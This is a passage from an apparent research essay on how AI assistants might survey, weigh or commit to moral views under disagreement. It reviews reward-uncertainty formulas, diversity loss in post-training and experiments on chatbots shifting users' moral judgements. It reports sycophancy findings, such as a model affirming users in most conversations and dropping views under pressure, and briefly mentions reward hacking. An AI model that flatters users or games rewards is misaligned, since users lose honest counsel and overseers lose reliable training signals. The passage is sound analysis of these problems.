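For moral advice, the threshold would matter a great deal. With the reference model that recommends asking first 2% of the time and β = 1, a reward threshold of 5 raises asking first from 19% to 48% and lowers telling everything from 75% to 48%. At a threshold of 4, silence also counts as good, and each of the three answers gets about a third. At 7, asking first is the only good answer and serves as its own anchor, so the probabilities don't change. None of these results follows the credences, and MARA ignores all differences in value above the threshold.

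MARA also equalises the probabilities of individual texts rather than moral views. If 600 wordings of "tell him everything" and one wording of "say nothing" pass the threshold, "say nothing" gets a probability of 1 in 601. To give the two views equal weight, developers would first have to group the texts by meaning.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that outcomes end up with probabilities in proportion to their rewards. In the daughter's case, this would give asking first 8/21, or 38%, and the half-truth 3/21, or 14%. But adding 10 to all four rewards would change those shares to 30% and 21%. The advice would then depend on the zero point of a moral theory's scale,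 which is hard to justify because that point is often just a convention.

### Rewards that depend on which view is right

So far each answer has had a single reward, even when that reward was an average over two views. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from a probability distribution over an answer's reward and ask which single number should replace it in training. They call this number the effective reward, and derive two versions:

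Optimistic: β log E[exp(r/β)]

Pessimistic: −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

E is the average over the possible rewards. The optimistic version comes from treating exp(r/β) as the chance that an answer is optimal and averaging that chance over the uncertainty. In the pessimistic version, an adversary can replace the believed distribution with a worse one but incurs a KL penalty for doing so. This version is meant to discourage reward hacking, in which a model finds answers that score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them.

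When β is large, both versions approach the ordinary average, which MEC uses. As β shrinks, the optimistic version approaches the best possible reward and the pessimistic version the worst.

Hahami and colleagues present only theory and don't discuss moral views, but the formulas apply naturally if we treat each view's choiceworthiness as a possible reward and the credence in it as its probability. At β = 1, the effective rewards for telling the father everything are

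Optimistic: log(0.6 × e¹⁰ + 0.4 × e⁰) = log(13,216) ≈ 9.5

Pessimistic: −log(0.6 × e⁻¹⁰ + 0.4 × e⁰) ≈ −log(0.4) ≈ 0.9

Asking first is worth 8 on both views, so its effective reward is 8 in both versions. The table gives the results for all four options, with the probability of each under a uniform reference model in brackets.

| Recommendation | Average | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
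| Tell him everything | 6 (12%) | 9.5 (53%) | 0.9 (0.1%) |
| Ask him first | 8 (86%) | 8 (12%) | 8 (99%) |
| Say nothing | 4 (2%) | 9.1 (35%) | 0.5 (0.1%) |
| Tell him a half-truth | 3 (1%) | 3 (0.1%) | 3 (0.7%) |

The optimistic version gives telling everything the highest score, 9.5 against 8 for asking first, and even ranks silence above asking first. The resulting assistant spreads its answers between the two views, with exactly the distribution we would get by training one model on the honesty view and another on the welfare view, then using the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. These weights match the credences only because both views assign the same four scores in a different order. In general, each view's weight also depends on how large its rewards are. The optimistic version recommends asking first once β rises above about 4.6.

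The pessimistic version favours compromises, including poor ones. If the daughter can't ask her father first, the half-truth scores 3 and telling everything scores 0.9, so it recommends the half-truth. MEC would recommend telling everything. The pessimistic version scores each answer separately, so in effect it assumes that the welfare view is right when scoring disclosure and that the honesty view is right when scoring silence, although these assumptions can't both be true.

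Small values of β can also make fanaticism worse. In Baker's example, MEC scored the option worth 1,000,000 on the extreme theory at about 15. At β = 1, the optimistic version scores it at about 999,988, because a credence of 1 in 100,000 subtracts only log(100,000), or 11.5. The pessimistic version ignores the huge gain and follows the moderate theory, but a tiny credence in a huge loss would lower its score just as sharply as the huge gain raises the optimistic one.

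If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the two versions simplify to μ + σ²/2β and μ − σ²/2β. The second resembles a common method that subtracts a multiple of the variance when several reward models disagree. But moral disagreement with two separate peaks doesn't follow a normal distribution. The option of telling everything has a variance of 24, so at β = 1 the second formula gives 6 − 12 = −6, which is lower than either view's score. Hahami and colleagues show the same failure with an ensemble in which eight reward models score an answer highly and two score it poorly.

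They also note that the β for reward uncertainty can differ from the β for departing from the reference model. Using separate values would let developers choose how cautious the assistant is about moral uncertainty without changing how closely it follows the reference model.

### Where models lose variety

The formulas describe what training would reach if it ran to completion, so measurements of real models are also needed. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo-2, through its training stages. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the variety in the original model's answers.

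| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Direct preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety while imitating the written reasoning of only two other models. Instruct learned from a wider range of sources, so it had more variety left to lose during preference training. Even so, preference training was not the largest cause of loss in either model.

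The reinforcement learning stage for Think and Instruct had no KL penalty, yet it removed little variety. Its rewards came from tasks with checkable answers, so training did not directly favour one side of a moral dispute. The result therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning on raters' preferences would also remove little variety.

Think lost 78% of its variety on PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested topics, but it may not have taken one side. In a separate test, its answers still contradicted one another more often than they agreed, and Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model was expressing different positions or was just incoherent. Instruct's answers were no longer contradictory on balance, which is better evidence of a single stance.

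Dierking and colleagues tested values more directly by training models to favour one side of cultural disagreements. With the same number of training steps, a weaker penalty made models harder to steer to the other side, under both reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation. In most failures, the model couldn't identify which of two answers expressed the other side when asked. The loss was reversible, at least in Llama-3.1. After a little fine-tuning on questions about which answer expressed which side, the model recognised and followed both sides on more than 90% of new questions, up from almost none, and largely kept its trained default.

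More training can also restore variety if the examples contain it. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured how often two independent answers to the same question match. If survey respondents split 60/40 on a question, the chance that two of their answers match is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A model that splits 95/5 has a chance of about 0.91, which is 1.74 times as high. On three large opinion surveys, this ratio of model to respondents was between 1.6 and 2.9 for three of the four instruction-tuned models they tested. Supervised fine-tuning on enough survey responses brought the ratio close to 1 for all four.

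They also proved that the gap between the model's chance of a match and the population's is at most the square root of the forward KL from the population to the model. Supervised fine-tuning lowers that KL, so the gap must close as the fit improves. But a ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee that the model favours the same answers as the population, since a model with a 40/60 split has the same chance of a match as a population with a 60/40 split. Skobelev and colleagues add that more data won't remove distortions caused by the preference objective itself.

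### Raters' taste for typical text

Equal rewards would at least preserve the reference model's ratio between two equally good answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters don't reward equally good answers equally, because people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. They model the reward as

r(y) = true quality + α log π_ref(y)

where α measures the taste for text that the reference model finds probable. Inserting this into the formula for the optimum gives

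π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(true quality / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

where ∝ means "proportional to". When several answers are equally good, training raises their original probabilities to the power γ and rescales them, just as a low sampling temperature does.

Zhang and colleagues estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters judged correctness and overall helpfulness separately. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness score, but raters tended to find the more typical one more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model they used to measure typicality. If α = 0.57 applied to whole recommendations, a 60/40 split between two equally good ones would become 65/35 at β = 1 and 94/6 at β = 0.1. These figures are only a rough guide, because the estimate used the average log-probability per token, not the probability of a whole answer.

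In a test on poems, the variety score of the Tulu 3 models fell from 45.4% before post-training to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after direct preference optimisation. Typicality bias could explain part of the second drop but not the first, which came before any training on preferences. Asking for five poems with their probabilities, instead of one poem, kept the score at around 30%. Much of the variety was therefore still in the model, just as GPT-4o could describe a 70/30 split that it couldn't produce.

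It isn't clear whether the bias extends to moral views. Zhang and colleagues held correctness fixed, but contested moral questions have no agreed measure of correctness. Both wording and content can be typical. A rater who likes familiar phrasing may like a familiar defence of silence as much as a familiar defence of disclosure. Training would then make the wording of each view more uniform without favouring either view. But if one view is itself more familiar, raters might favour it, and the assistant would drift towards whatever moral opinion was most common in its training text.

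Studies of moral judgment are consistent with the second possibility but don't establish it. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models with people on real dilemmas. Where people disagreed strongly, the models failed to capture the range of human judgments and relied on a narrower set of values. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of preference training from the effects of earlier stages. The range may also depend on which answers raters are given to compare. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) cites a study in which 21 leading models showed less variation in preferences than 15,000 people in five countries. If models like these write the answers, some views may never appear for raters to reward.

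Researchers could use two comparisons to test whether raters favour familiar wording, common moral views, or both. In the first, raters would choose between familiar and unfamiliar wordings of the same moral view. A preference for the familiar wording would show a bias towards typical phrasing. In the second, they would choose between different views in equally familiar wording. If even raters who don't hold the more common view tended to choose it, that would suggest that the bias extends to the views themselves.

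## What an assistant should do when people disagree

Even if developers removed every bias from raters' choices, they would still have to decide how the assistant should behave. That depends partly on the task. Users may ask an assistant to explain a dispute, advise them on a decision or act on their behalf, and an answer that works for one task can fail at another.

### Explaining, advising and acting

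If a student asks why people disagree about telling dying patients their prognosis, a survey of both views and the reasons for them fully answers her question. A survey may also help a daughter think about whether to tell her dying father his prognosis, but it doesn't settle which option she should take. Suppose she also lets an assistant manage her father's messages, and he writes to ask what his scan showed. The assistant can send him the results, ask how much he wants to know, refer him to his doctor or leave the message unanswered. All of these choices have consequences, including not answering, and a summary of the ethical debate would be no use to him.

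*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) draws a similar distinction between artificial moral advisers, which support a person who is deciding, and autonomous agents, which act in that person's place. Unless developers confine an agent so tightly that they can foresee every ethical conflict it will face and settle them all in advance, it has to handle some as they arise.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) tests models on such conflicts with forced choices, so they can't hedge or present both sides. In one scenario, an engineer dealing with a chemical spill asks an agent to enter an intervention code, but the agent's instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. The agent has little time and must either enter the code or not. With more time, an agent can often hand the decision back. The messaging assistant could ask the daughter before replying, if her father can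 wait.

### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Sorensen and colleagues, introduced the distinction between Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism. Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable. A model can cover that range in separate answers or combine the opinions in one. The table shows which behaviour is closest to each kind of pluralism and what the daughter might get.

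| Kind of pluralism | Closest behaviour | What the daughter might get |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Survey | Both views, with their reasons |
| Steerable | Commit on request | The honesty view's advice, if she asks for it |
| Distributional | Spread by population share | One view's advice, which may differ on the next run |

The list omits blending views and weighing them. A blend may be an answer nobody holds, and weighing needs credences and stakes, which a record of people's opinions doesn't supply. Wu and Bodhwani also distinguish representing a range of preferences from finding one broadly acceptable response, though they grant that finding one can be useful when a system must choose an action.

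Overton pluralism can leave out the best option. If an assistant lists only what each view recommends most, the daughter will read about full disclosure and silence but not about asking first, because neither view ranks that highest. When an assistant surveys views to give advice, it should therefore include good options that no view ranks first.

Distributional pluralism is balanced only across many users, and very different assistants can produce the same balance. Suppose 600 of 1,000 daughters already lean towards disclosure and 400 towards silence, and each hears only one view from the assistant. One assistant ignores their leanings and chooses at random, recommending disclosure with 60% probability and silence with 40%. On average, 520 daughters will hear the view they already hold and 480 will hear the other. A second assistant always agrees with the user, so all 1,000 hear their own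 view. Both assistants recommend disclosure about 600 times and silence about 400 times, so we can't distinguish them by counting their answers.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that training on human preferences teaches models sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whoever is asking. They warn that a sycophantic system can look pluralistic simply because its users hold different views.

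The best argument for spreading is that it keeps a society's opinions varied when many people consult the same system. But if two sisters separately asked the first assistant about the same father, they would get opposite advice 48% of the time, with no reason for the difference. An answer that surveys the views also preserves the minority view, and presents it to every user. Spreading is more useful for simulating how a population would answer than for advising its members.

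### Candour and false balance

An assistant that commits to one view answers the daughter's question about what she should do, and it may also be more candid than one that hedges. Suppose moral argument supports a credence of 0.95 in the honesty view. Giving each view a paragraph of equal length and warmth would create false balance by suggesting that the arguments for them are about equally good. In 2024, a comment on *On OpenAI's Model Spec* made this complaint about the first version of OpenAI's rules for its models. According to the comment, institutions that don't want to look biased often present both sides vaguely, but this isn't good enough when the stakes are high.

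Committing to one moral view requires sound judgement, and models' moral verdicts often depend on things that shouldn't matter. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) kept the underlying conflict the same but changed how the story was told and how the question was asked. Either change could flip a verdict. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports a comparison of three versions of Llama 3.1. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot strongly favoured inaction, and its verdicts depended on how a yes-or-no question was worded. The pretrained version and one fine-tuned on psychology experiments had neither bias.

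Training a model to be more decisive doesn't necessarily improve its moral judgment. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), rewarding a model for the quality of its moral arguments made it commit more readily and change its verdicts less. But it also accepted the user's framing more often and got worse at identifying the morals of fables. The fable test is narrow, since it allows only one correct moral per story, but the results are still a reason not to assume that a steady, well-argued answer is sound. *Who Gets the Kidney?* adds that human indecision can reflect real moral conflict, so a model that almost never hesitates may convey more confidence than the people who normally make such decisions.

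Letting the user choose the perspective avoids imposing one on her, but it can also help her rationalise a decision she has already made. The model in *Consistency Is Not Validity* learned to argue for any assigned ethical framework in the same confident tone. Someone who had already decided to keep the truth from her father could ask such a model for a polished argument from whichever framework supports her.

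### Stakes and whose credences to use

An assistant that weighs the views considers how bad each mistake would be, and it can recommend an option that no view ranks first. Weighing the views also always produces a choice, except when options tie, so it suits agents better than surveying them does.

People seem to like the kind of answer that weighing often produces. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) added compromises and reframings to 307 dilemmas, some for advisers and some for agents. Both people and models consistently preferred the compromises, and they agreed with each other more about these new options. Models' alternatives generally got better quality ratings than people's, though there was a trade-off between how well an alternative was constructed and how practical it was. The finding supports looking for a third option before taking a side, though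 a preference for the compromises doesn't prove that they were right.

It is also the best evidence for blending, although blending, unlike weighing, can't tell asking first from the half-truth.

The main difficulty with weighing is deciding whose credences to use. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that we can't say whether a system is aligned without saying for whom. He distinguishes the people and companies a system acts for from the people it affects, and notes that it can serve the first group well at the expense of the second. Here the daughter is the user, and her father, who has the most to lose, isn't in the conversation. If the assistant adopts her credences, it respects her judgement but may only repeat it back to her. If it adopts its developers' credences, a few people's moral opinions shape the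 advice everyone gets.

People who disagree sharply about the two views can still agree on what she should do, because asking him first comes out best at any credence in the honesty view between 0.2 and 0.8. If she can't ask him, the recommendation switches from silence to full disclosure at a credence of 0.5, so a brother at 0.45 and a sister at 0.55 would get opposite advice.

In the first case, an assistant could simply recommend asking. In the second, it should tell the daughter that the answer depends on how much weight she gives to honesty, and help her think about that. The scores are open to dispute as well as the credences, so the assistant should also check whether its recommendation stays the same under reasonable changes to them. These checks would also show when an extreme theory with a tiny credence determines the recommendation.

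An agent that can't consult anyone should also consider which of its actions it can undo. The messaging assistant can ask the father how much he wants to know and still send him the results an hour later, but it can't make him forget them once he has read them.

### Autonomy and the reach of one system

Supporters of surveying would leave the final judgement to the user. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) explain in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* why many philosophers distrust moral deference, which means believing something is right because someone else said so. It can stunt a person's moral growth and make her views less her own. If she changes her mind because she finds the reasons convincing, she is using her own judgement.

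Another argument concerns legitimacy. Nobody elected an AI company to settle whether honesty matters more than peace of mind. A priest or a friend may also have firm views, but each advises few people, and other advisers disagree. A widely used assistant that consistently favors one side pushes millions of people toward it.

The strength of this argument depends on how much AI advice changes people's minds. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two versions of GPT-4o, one given deontological principles, which judge actions by moral rules, and the other given utilitarian principles, which judge them by their consequences. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two chatbots and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged them again,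 alone.

The harmful act would lead to a better outcome overall in only half of the dilemmas, so Lyu and colleagues could compare the answers to estimate each person's deontological and utilitarian inclinations separately. After the discussions, the group with the deontological chatbot had the stronger deontological inclination, by 0.90 standard deviations, and the other group had the stronger utilitarian inclination, by 0.98. Two weeks later, the gaps had narrowed to 0.53 and 0.73.

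The second experiment had 274 American participants, including a control group that used no chatbot. Compared with that group, the deontological chatbot raised deontological inclination by 0.77 standard deviations, and the utilitarian one raised utilitarian inclination by 0.67. Participants then rated 11 proposed policies, including legal euthanasia, mandatory vaccination and firearm restrictions. The rise in deontological inclination predicted a lower willingness to vote for each policy. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to a reluctance to endorse any change that might break a moral rule. The rise in utilitarian inclination had no such effect.

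Both experiments measured people's inclinations with the dilemmas they had just discussed, so part of the lasting effect may come from remembering those cases. The policy results are also indirect, because they estimate only the influence that came through the change in inclination.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) had 53 people discuss four moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to make their judgements stricter or more lenient, and four with a control chatbot. The first chatbot shifted their judgements in the intended direction by 0.74 to 1.58 standard deviations, and the shift grew to between 1.04 and 2.07 after two weeks. The control chatbot didn't change their judgements. Participants found the two chatbots equally likable and convincing and didn't notice that one was trying to persuade them. The sample is small, and most assistants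 aren't instructed to push a moral view.

### Why people follow the advice

Landes and colleagues used more ordinary dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns it would sell for $300 online. GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice for either the selfish or the altruistic choice. In the first study, 189 people read advice on six dilemmas and rated what should be done on a 100-point scale. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. It made no significant difference whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a man with a doctorate in philosophy, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

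In the second study, 490 people first asked a chatbot their own questions. It gave half of them absurd replies, such as recommending interpretive dance to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share of the work. When the chatbot later gave sensible advice about the laptop or a used car, these people followed it about as much as those who had received good replies all along.

The third study, with 663 people, varied the reasons given for a selfish recommendation. Some participants read good reasons, some read only a restatement of the dilemma, with no reasons, and some read nonsense, such as that laptops may become sentient and feel underappreciated. Good reasons were not significantly more persuasive than none, although the study could have missed a small difference. A recommendation without reasons moved people 6.9 points towards the selfish choice, and one with nonsense reasons moved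 them 6.9 points away. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about a dilemma in which sacrificing one person would save five.

Landes and colleagues infer that people check advice for obvious faults, then defer to it if it seems good enough. If so, an assistant that commits to one moral view can't protect users' autonomy just by explaining its reasons, because many users will take the recommendation and ignore the argument.

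*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found no statistically significant differences in charitable giving between people advised by a chatbot, people advised by a human and people given no advice. The final sample was 572 people, some of whom served as advisers. The others decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, either alone or after discussing it with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant. They rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but average donations were £25.80 after chatbot advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice.

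The conversations suggest an explanation. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount while advising people, the average was £36.70, close to the human advisers' £35.90. The model affirmed what the user was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers, and never openly challenged anyone.

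These findings are compatible if influence depends on whether a system keeps arguing for the same side. The chatbots that changed people's judgements had instructions to favour a side, or the researchers chose a side for them, while ChatGPT-5.5 adapted to each user. But decisions about real money may also be harder to change than opinions rated on a scale. Either way, an assistant that has little influence because it agrees with everyone isn't leaving users to reason for themselves, since it gives them no opposing view to consider.

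These experiments support surveying only indirectly. Landes et al. and Lyu et al. tested chatbots that took sides, not ones that described several views, so their results don't show how much a survey would influence people. A survey isn't automatically neutral, since someone must decide which views to include, how to order them and how sympathetically to describe them. It can also fail to help a user who understands both sides and still doesn't know what to do.

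The assistant can describe both views to the daughter and still recommend that she ask her father first, explaining that this recommendation does well on either view. She can then see what she would have to believe to reject it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how the company wants its general-purpose Claude models to behave. The company's summary, *Claude's new constitution*, says the ethics section's central aim is to make Claude a "good, wise, and virtuous agent" that handles real decisions with judgement and sensitivity, including under moral uncertainty and disagreement. This aim describes a character and leaves Claude to judge which of the five behaviours suits each case. Anthropic may add guidelines on specific subjects, such as medical advice, but these should never conflict with the constitution.

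OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) takes a more rule-based approach. The October 2025 version consists mostly of direct instructions to the model, with a chain of command for resolving conflicts between them. In its February 2025 update, OpenAI encouraged thoughtful answers to politically or culturally sensitive questions, as long as the model didn't promote an agenda. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on that version, lists a rule to assume an objective point of view and another to present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. The first rule is closest to surveying, and the second to steerable pluralism.

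The ban on promoting an agenda clearly applies to elections, but its meaning for private decisions is less clear. Advising the daughter to ask her father first favours no political side, though it rests on a moral judgement about what he is owed. Anthropic's emphasis on judgement leaves more room for such advice, but it also makes the model's behaviour harder for outsiders to predict.

Publishing these documents partly answers the worry about legitimacy, because people can criticise a policy they can read. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". Publication helps with understanding, but whether users shape the policy depends on what the company does with their objections.

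### When the user pushes back

An assistant may describe both views in its first answer, then drop one as soon as the user objects. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that pluralism requires disagreement to stay visible within each conversation, and they name three habits that would help. Scoping means marking the limits of a view, for example by calling it one of several reasonable ones. Signalling means pointing out a conflict of values instead of hiding it. Repair means changing position for a reason, not because the user is insistent or annoyed.

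Suppose the daughter replies that her father must never find out, and then repeats it more angrily. She has added no argument, so the assistant should acknowledge her distress and still mention his claim to be told. If she says instead that he told his doctor last month that he didn't want any figures, she has given the assistant a good reason to change its advice. Giving way would look equally agreeable in both cases, but it would improve the advice only in the second.

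Vishwarupe and colleagues tried out a score for this distinction on contested questions, using 198 cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 for GPT-4o. Both models tended to follow the user's view, and their repairs were poor. They present this as a small illustration and concede that someone has to decide which revisions count as principled. A rater who holds the welfare view might see a sound reason where another sees only pressure.

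Their argument is about how firmly an assistant should hold its position, but an assistant can also help a user live with uncertainty. *Staying with the Uncertainty* (Greco, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared three styles of adviser designed to do this. One offered more perspectives, one kept the tension between values open, and one encouraged reflection on the process of deciding. The controls were an ordinary adviser, a persuasive one and a sycophantic one. The three uncertainty styles differed in the quality of engagement they sustained, but not in how much they changed users' positions.

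All the users in that study were language models playing people with assigned personas, and no single model was the best stand-in for human users. Some models reproduced human ambiguity through differences between personas, and others through hedging within each persona. The study shows that advisers can follow these advising styles and produce recognisably different conversations. It can't show how a frightened daughter would react to an adviser that left the tension unresolved.

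### Contested questions and mere dissent

Almost every moral claim has someone who rejects it, so an assistant that surveyed every disagreement would constantly produce false balance. Covering the reasonable answers depends on defining the Overton window, which *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* acknowledges may be hard.

The number of people who hold a moral view is a poor test of whether it is justified. A poll in the United States of the 1850s would have made slavery look like a contested question, but the number of its defenders did nothing to justify it. A minority view can also be well supported. Wu and Bodhwani define the target of Overton pluralism as a set of views that people have put forward or checked as relevant or defensible, regardless of how common each view is.

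A better test begins by separating facts from values, as the comment on OpenAI's first Model Spec recommended. Some people believe that discussing a prognosis frankly destroys patients' hope. This is a factual claim, and Fortunato and colleagues cited evidence against it, so an assistant should report that evidence instead of giving both sides equal space. But agreeing on the facts wouldn't settle whether the father's claim to the truth outweighs his peace of mind, which is a question of values. Vishwarupe and colleagues similarly describe value pluralism as disagreement that is partly about which facts matter.

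A question is contested in the relevant sense if informed people still disagree after hearing the other side, and each side appeals to something its opponents also recognise as important. The dispute over the daughter's father passes this test, since people who favour disclosure also care about his distress, and people who favour silence usually accept that there is a moral reason not to lie to him. Disagreement about values isn't enough on its own. Suppose a son wants to hide the prognosis so that his father won't change his will. The son may sincerely think this is fair, but it is wrong on the honesty view, and the welfare view doesn't support it, because the secret is for the son's benefit.

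Someone still has to apply the test, and developers may be too quick to judge their opponents unreasonable. Snoswell and colleagues found that only 10 of 69 studies of models' moral competence assessed whether verdicts were reasonable rather than whether they matched a reference answer. One partial safeguard is to have people from each side judge whether the other side's case deserves a hearing. Another is for the assistant to say when it has left out a view and why, so that users who hold it can object.

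## Training an assistant to weigh views or present several

After developers decide which moral views deserve consideration, they still have to train the model to present them. They can directly reward the behaviour they want, but weighing views and presenting several require different training data.

| Behaviour | What goes in | What training optimises | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | One framework's verdict on each case | Agreement with that verdict | The framework's answer |
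| Survey | A list of views on each question | The share of the list that an answer covers | One answer describing several views |
| Spread | The share of people who chose each answer | Log loss against those shares | Different answers on different runs |
| Weigh | Each option's score on each view, and a credence in each view | The credence-weighted total | The option with the highest total |

### Penalising unclear answers

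In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) trained each model to commit to one moral framework. They took 680 dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed and had Claude Sonnet 4 decide each one by the principles of utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics in turn. They then trained a separate copy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, for each framework. A decision that matched the framework earned 3 points, a decision against it lost 1, and an unclear answer lost 3. The model could earn up to 2 more points for using the framework's vocabulary in its reasoning.

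Under this scheme, a model with no idea what the framework recommends does better by guessing than by hedging. Models already hedge less than people do, even when the options include a coin flip, as in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, and this penalty would discourage hedging further.

On 50 new dilemmas, the utilitarian model's score for utilitarianism rose from 0.207 to 0.964, and the deontological model's score for deontology rose from 0.207 to 0.657. The three frameworks' scores always add up to 1, so 0.964 is not the share of decisions that were utilitarian. Training for virtue ethics didn't help, possibly because the model already leaned that way, with a score of 0.586 before training.

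### Rewarding coverage

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to survey several views without an explicit instruction to do so. Their data came from ValuePrism, a collection of social situations with perspectives that a language model wrote and people reviewed. They removed duplicates and made sure each situation had at least five distinct perspectives. A larger model then wrote 16,000 example answers, from which the small models learned to list perspectives and then give a readable summary.

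Reinforcement learning came next. The method, OP-GRPO, compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. The basic formula for the score is

reward = 1.5 × coverage + 0.3 × uniqueness + format

Coverage is the share of reference perspectives that the answer's list matches. Uniqueness is the number of distinct perspectives in the list divided by the number of entries. The format reward, worth up to 0.2, encourages the layout the scoring program needs.

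Measuring coverage requires deciding when two sentences express the same perspective. A similarity model helps, but sentences about one situation share many words, so several entries can match the same reference. Fu and colleagues accept a pair only if each sentence is the other's best match and the similarity score passes a threshold. They then set both sentences aside and repeat the search, so no reference counts twice.

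Fu and colleagues tested the results with a different model, which estimated how likely it was that an answer expressed each reference perspective. When explicitly asked for several perspectives, the untrained Qwen2.5-3B averaged 27.2 out of 100. After training, it averaged 46.7 without being asked, while the much larger GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 when asked. The improvement depended on accurate matching. On questions with five reference perspectives, the trained model scored 54.6, but only 30.1 when it was trained without one-to-one matching and with an unadapted similarity model. The untrained model scored 33.2 on these questions when explicitly asked for several perspectives.

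The gain was much smaller on OP-Bench, an outside test of how well answers represent people's views. The 3B model's score rose from 0.326 to 0.359, and GPT-5.4 did better than any of the trained models. Some of the larger gain may therefore come from learning what ValuePrism's perspectives tend to look like.

Rewarding coverage encourages padding. Without the uniqueness reward, the model's answers kept getting longer after the first 20 training steps but covered no more perspectives. With it, their length levelled off, and the uniqueness score on questions with ten references rose from 89.8% to 98.0%. But weighting uniqueness as heavily as coverage lowered the coverage score on five-perspective questions from 54.6 to 43.7.

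The uniqueness reward does not exclude weak views. Suppose an answer to the daughter lists five distinct perspectives, three of which match the five references. Without the format reward, its score is 1.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.2. Adding a sixth entry that repeats one of the five in different words would lower the score to 1.15. Adding a distinct but silly perspective instead, such as that bad news is unluckier on a Tuesday, would leave the score at 1.2, or raise it by 0.3 if the perspective happened to match one of the remaining references.

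Every reference also counts equally, however well supported it is, and the reward doesn't depend on whether the answer mentions evidence against a view. The surveys an assistant learns to write this way can therefore be no better balanced than the reference list. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their list may favour the values of majority groups. Developers could give better-supported perspectives more weight and deduct points for perspectives in the answer that match no reference. But the deduction would also penalise good ideas missing from the list, which might include asking the father first.

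### Matching the shares in a survey

To make a model spread its answers, developers can train it on the proportions in which people gave theirs. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, did this with OpinionQA, a set of 1,506 multiple-choice questions from surveys of Americans. One question asks what priority the federal government should give to spending more on education. Of the respondents, 53.8% chose "a top priority", 34.0% chose an important but not top priority, and the rest chose a lower priority or none. The training loss for each question is

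−Σ (share of respondents choosing v) × log (model's probability of v)

where v runs over the answer letters. This is log loss averaged over the respondents, so it is lowest when the model reproduces their split.

Jo measured the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability must move, and how far along the answer scale, to turn one distribution into the other. Fine-tuning a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters reduced the average distance from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions it hadn't seen. Choosing the best single sampling temperature for all questions reduced it to 0.17 alone, so part of the original mismatch was overconfidence. Fine-tuning can also correct a model that ranks the answers in the wrong order, which changing the temperature can't do. Training on one topic, such as politics, nearly always improved the match on others, such as trust in institutions.

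The side effects, observed in copies of one very small model, were hard to predict. The copy trained on opinion surveys did worse on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Another copy, trained on short answers from the game show *Family Feud*, did better on that test but left about a third of its short stories unfinished and often told jokes without the punchline.

A more serious limitation for an assistant is that the survey training hardly affected ordinary conversation. Jo asked the model for its thoughts on the death penalty and universal healthcare 100 times each, before and after training, and saw no difference in its answers. Training a model to match survey shares when it picks a lettered answer evidently doesn't make it vary its views when it writes freely.

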